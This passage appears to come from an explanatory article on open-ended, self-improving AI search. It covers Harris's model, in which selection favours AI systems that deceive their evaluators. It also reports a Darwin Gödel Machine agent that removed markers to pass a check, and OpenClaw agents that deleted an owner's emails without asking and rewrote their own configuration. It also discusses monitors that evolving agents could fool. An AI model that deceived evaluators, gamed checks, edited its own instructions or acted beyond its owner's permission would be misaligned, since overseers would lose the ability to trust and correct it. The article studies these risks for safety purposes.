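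Other successors changed how the search chooses parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is based on the observation that the best coder may not have the best descendants. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search with a measure of how productive an agent's clade is, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% on a 60-task version of SWE-bench, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports 78.3% for a later system on the same version. The systems used different language models, so the scores do not show how much of the progress came from better search.

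*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents they score. The objective stays fixed within each stretch of the run but can change between stretches, somewhat as rivals in nature change what counts as fit. This helped with writing papers and proofs, which no fixed benchmark can score directly. It also made the standard for judging the agents partly a product of the search itself.

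### Harris's model of self-designing AI

Harris derived the Price equation for ordinary biological populations and built a separate model for AI systems that design their successors. Mutations in DNA are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI may deliberately design a successor that has little in common with itself. Harris therefore replaces the landscape of neighbouring genotypes with a branching tree, in which each program leads to the programs it might design and no path returns to an earlier program. A program's fitness in this model is the amount of computing power people give it, and people do not control which successors it proposes.

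Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. In the simplest case, the tree has no branches, and each AI designs a single successor slightly worse than itself. There are no alternatives to select from, so fitness can fall to zero.

When there are branches, immediate fitness can be misleading. Suppose AI A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while AI B has a fitness of 1.5 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is twice as large as B's. After two generations the lines are equal, and after ten, B's is 256 times as large as A's. Harris calls the long-run growth rate of a line its lineage exponent, which here is 1 for A and 2 for B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a similar idea when it judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants.

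Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which then only copies itself. Locked copies preserve what earlier designs achieved, somewhat like the archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine. But they eventually make up almost the whole population, so nearly all the computing power goes to programs that no longer produce new designs. High average fitness also does not guarantee safety, because a single catastrophic program could do enough harm to outweigh the good done by all the others.

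The model also covers AI systems that gain computing power by deceiving the people who evaluate them. Suppose genuine ability can add up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 3 more. An honest AI can reach 10 at most, while an equally able but fully deceptive one reaches 13. If these two types start in equal numbers and copy themselves exactly, the deceptive type outnumbers the honest one by almost 14 to 1 after ten generations. Harris proves more generally that selection drives both ability and deception to their maximum in programs that meet the locking condition, provided the two are inherited independently.

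The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Honest AI systems could outcompete deceptive ones if deceiving people took resources away from useful work, or if evaluators caught and removed enough deceivers. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, alliances, and any reaction by an AI to what people or other AIs do. Harris calls the conclusions provisional. Still, regardless of these details, people get more of whatever they actually reward, and an evaluator who cannot tell usefulness from a convincing show of it rewards both.

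Harris suggests allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators, but Harris acknowledges that it would not eliminate reward hacking in general. For example, the agent that removed the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine had passed a fully automatic check. Objective tests are also hardest to write for the qualities people most want in a safe AI, such as honesty when nobody is watching.

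### Models of what people find interesting

An open-ended search needs a way to tell worthwhile novelty from trivial novelty. A household robot could keep learning slightly different ways to arrange the cutlery forever. Researchers have tried many formulas for novelty, but searches have repeatedly found ways to score well on them without doing anything worthwhile. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed asking a language model to judge what is worthwhile, since it was trained on a great deal of writing about what people find interesting or boring.

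The system mainly trains an agent on tasks where its success rate is changing, a sign that it is learning or forgetting something. Given the tasks the agent already does well, a language model classifies the others as interesting or boring to learn next. The system then multiplies the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001. One experiment used a simplified, two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring variations such as collecting a different number of logs, and 1,023 extremely difficult tasks. Without this weighting, an agent that could learn the interesting and boring tasks equally well would spend only a seventh of its practice on the interesting ones. With it, the share would rise to more than 99% if the language model classified every task correctly. Agents trained this way learned better than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by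 changes in success rate alone.

The researchers had decided beforehand which 15 tasks were interesting, so the experiment shows that a language model can match their judgement in a small game. It is less clear how well such a model would judge inventions nobody has seen before. When Gemini replaced people in the rebuilt Picbreeder, it kept publishing variations on a few shapes until the researchers gave it different personalities. A search could also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The game agents had little chance to do this, because the judge saw only lists of tasks. An agent that described its own inventions to the judge could gain by exaggerating them, as in Harris's model.

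Even a perfect judge of interestingness would not make a search safe, because a new way to make a pathogen more infectious would be very interesting. The paper does not claim that it would, and opens by saying that the benefits of more powerful AI depend on solving the problem of safety.

### Safety checks that expire

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that this safety work should come before anyone deploys open-ended agents. They derive part of the problem from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. Under its novelty condition, an observer who stops learning will always meet later outputs that are harder to predict. A system that passes a safety check may therefore go on to produce something the check did not cover.

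The same definition is also partly reassuring, because its learnability condition requires that an observer's predictions improve with continued observation. This favours constant monitoring over a single test before release, though in practice it depends on whether observers can study the outputs as fast as the system produces them. Unpredictable outputs can also be harmless, like the car that descended from a face on Picbreeder, which nobody could have predicted.

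Sheth and colleagues use evolution to explain how an open-ended AI could become misaligned. They write that evolution optimised inclusive fitness, but humans pursue proxies such as sugar. In the same passage, they say that open-ended systems, unlike ordinary AI, do not optimise a fixed objective. Taken literally, this makes evolution an odd example, because they describe it as optimising fitness. The argument is consistent under the three levels of Ecoffet and colleagues, because agents can depart from an explicit incentive even when the search has no target product.

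The paper's best current examples come from OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. When one copy compressed its memory, it lost its owner's instruction to ask before acting and began deleting the owner's emails. Another reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues present these individual incidents only as early signs, since such agents are not yet fully open-ended. The second incident is still a useful warning that an agent can drift without an evolving population, because it can edit the text that guides it.

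The paper proposes several remedies, and does not present any of them as complete:

- Simple monitors screen every output and pass suspicious ones to more capable models or to people. People cannot read everything, and complex outputs are hard to judge even with time.
- Overseers evolve alongside the system so that they can recognise new kinds of failure. If an agent's survival depends on an overseer's verdict, however, the search may favour agents that fool it.
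- Limits on how far each new output may differ from earlier ones give people time to catch up, at the price of slower discovery.
- The search stays close to behaviour that people already know to be safe. This may cut it off from the unlikely stepping stones that are the reason for using open-ended search.

Sheth and colleagues argue that no system can maximise speed, novelty and safety at once, and that designers should decide openly which to give up. They do not prove that the conflict is unavoidable, and open-ended search can improve safety, for instance by inventing varied attacks that expose a model's weaknesses. But how much novelty is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure would do, so a program that generates strange pictures needs less restraint than one that designs drugs.

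Ecoffet and colleagues had proposed a way to measure the conflict. Their test gives a search one list of things to discover and another of things it must never discover, then checks whether it can find everything on the first list without ever trying a successful example from the second. This is difficult because a search normally has to try something to learn what it does. The Darwin Gödel Machine could safely produce dozens of broken agents because each ran in a sealed-off environment with a strict time limit. If failures could escape, a search would need a way to identify the dangerous ones before running them.
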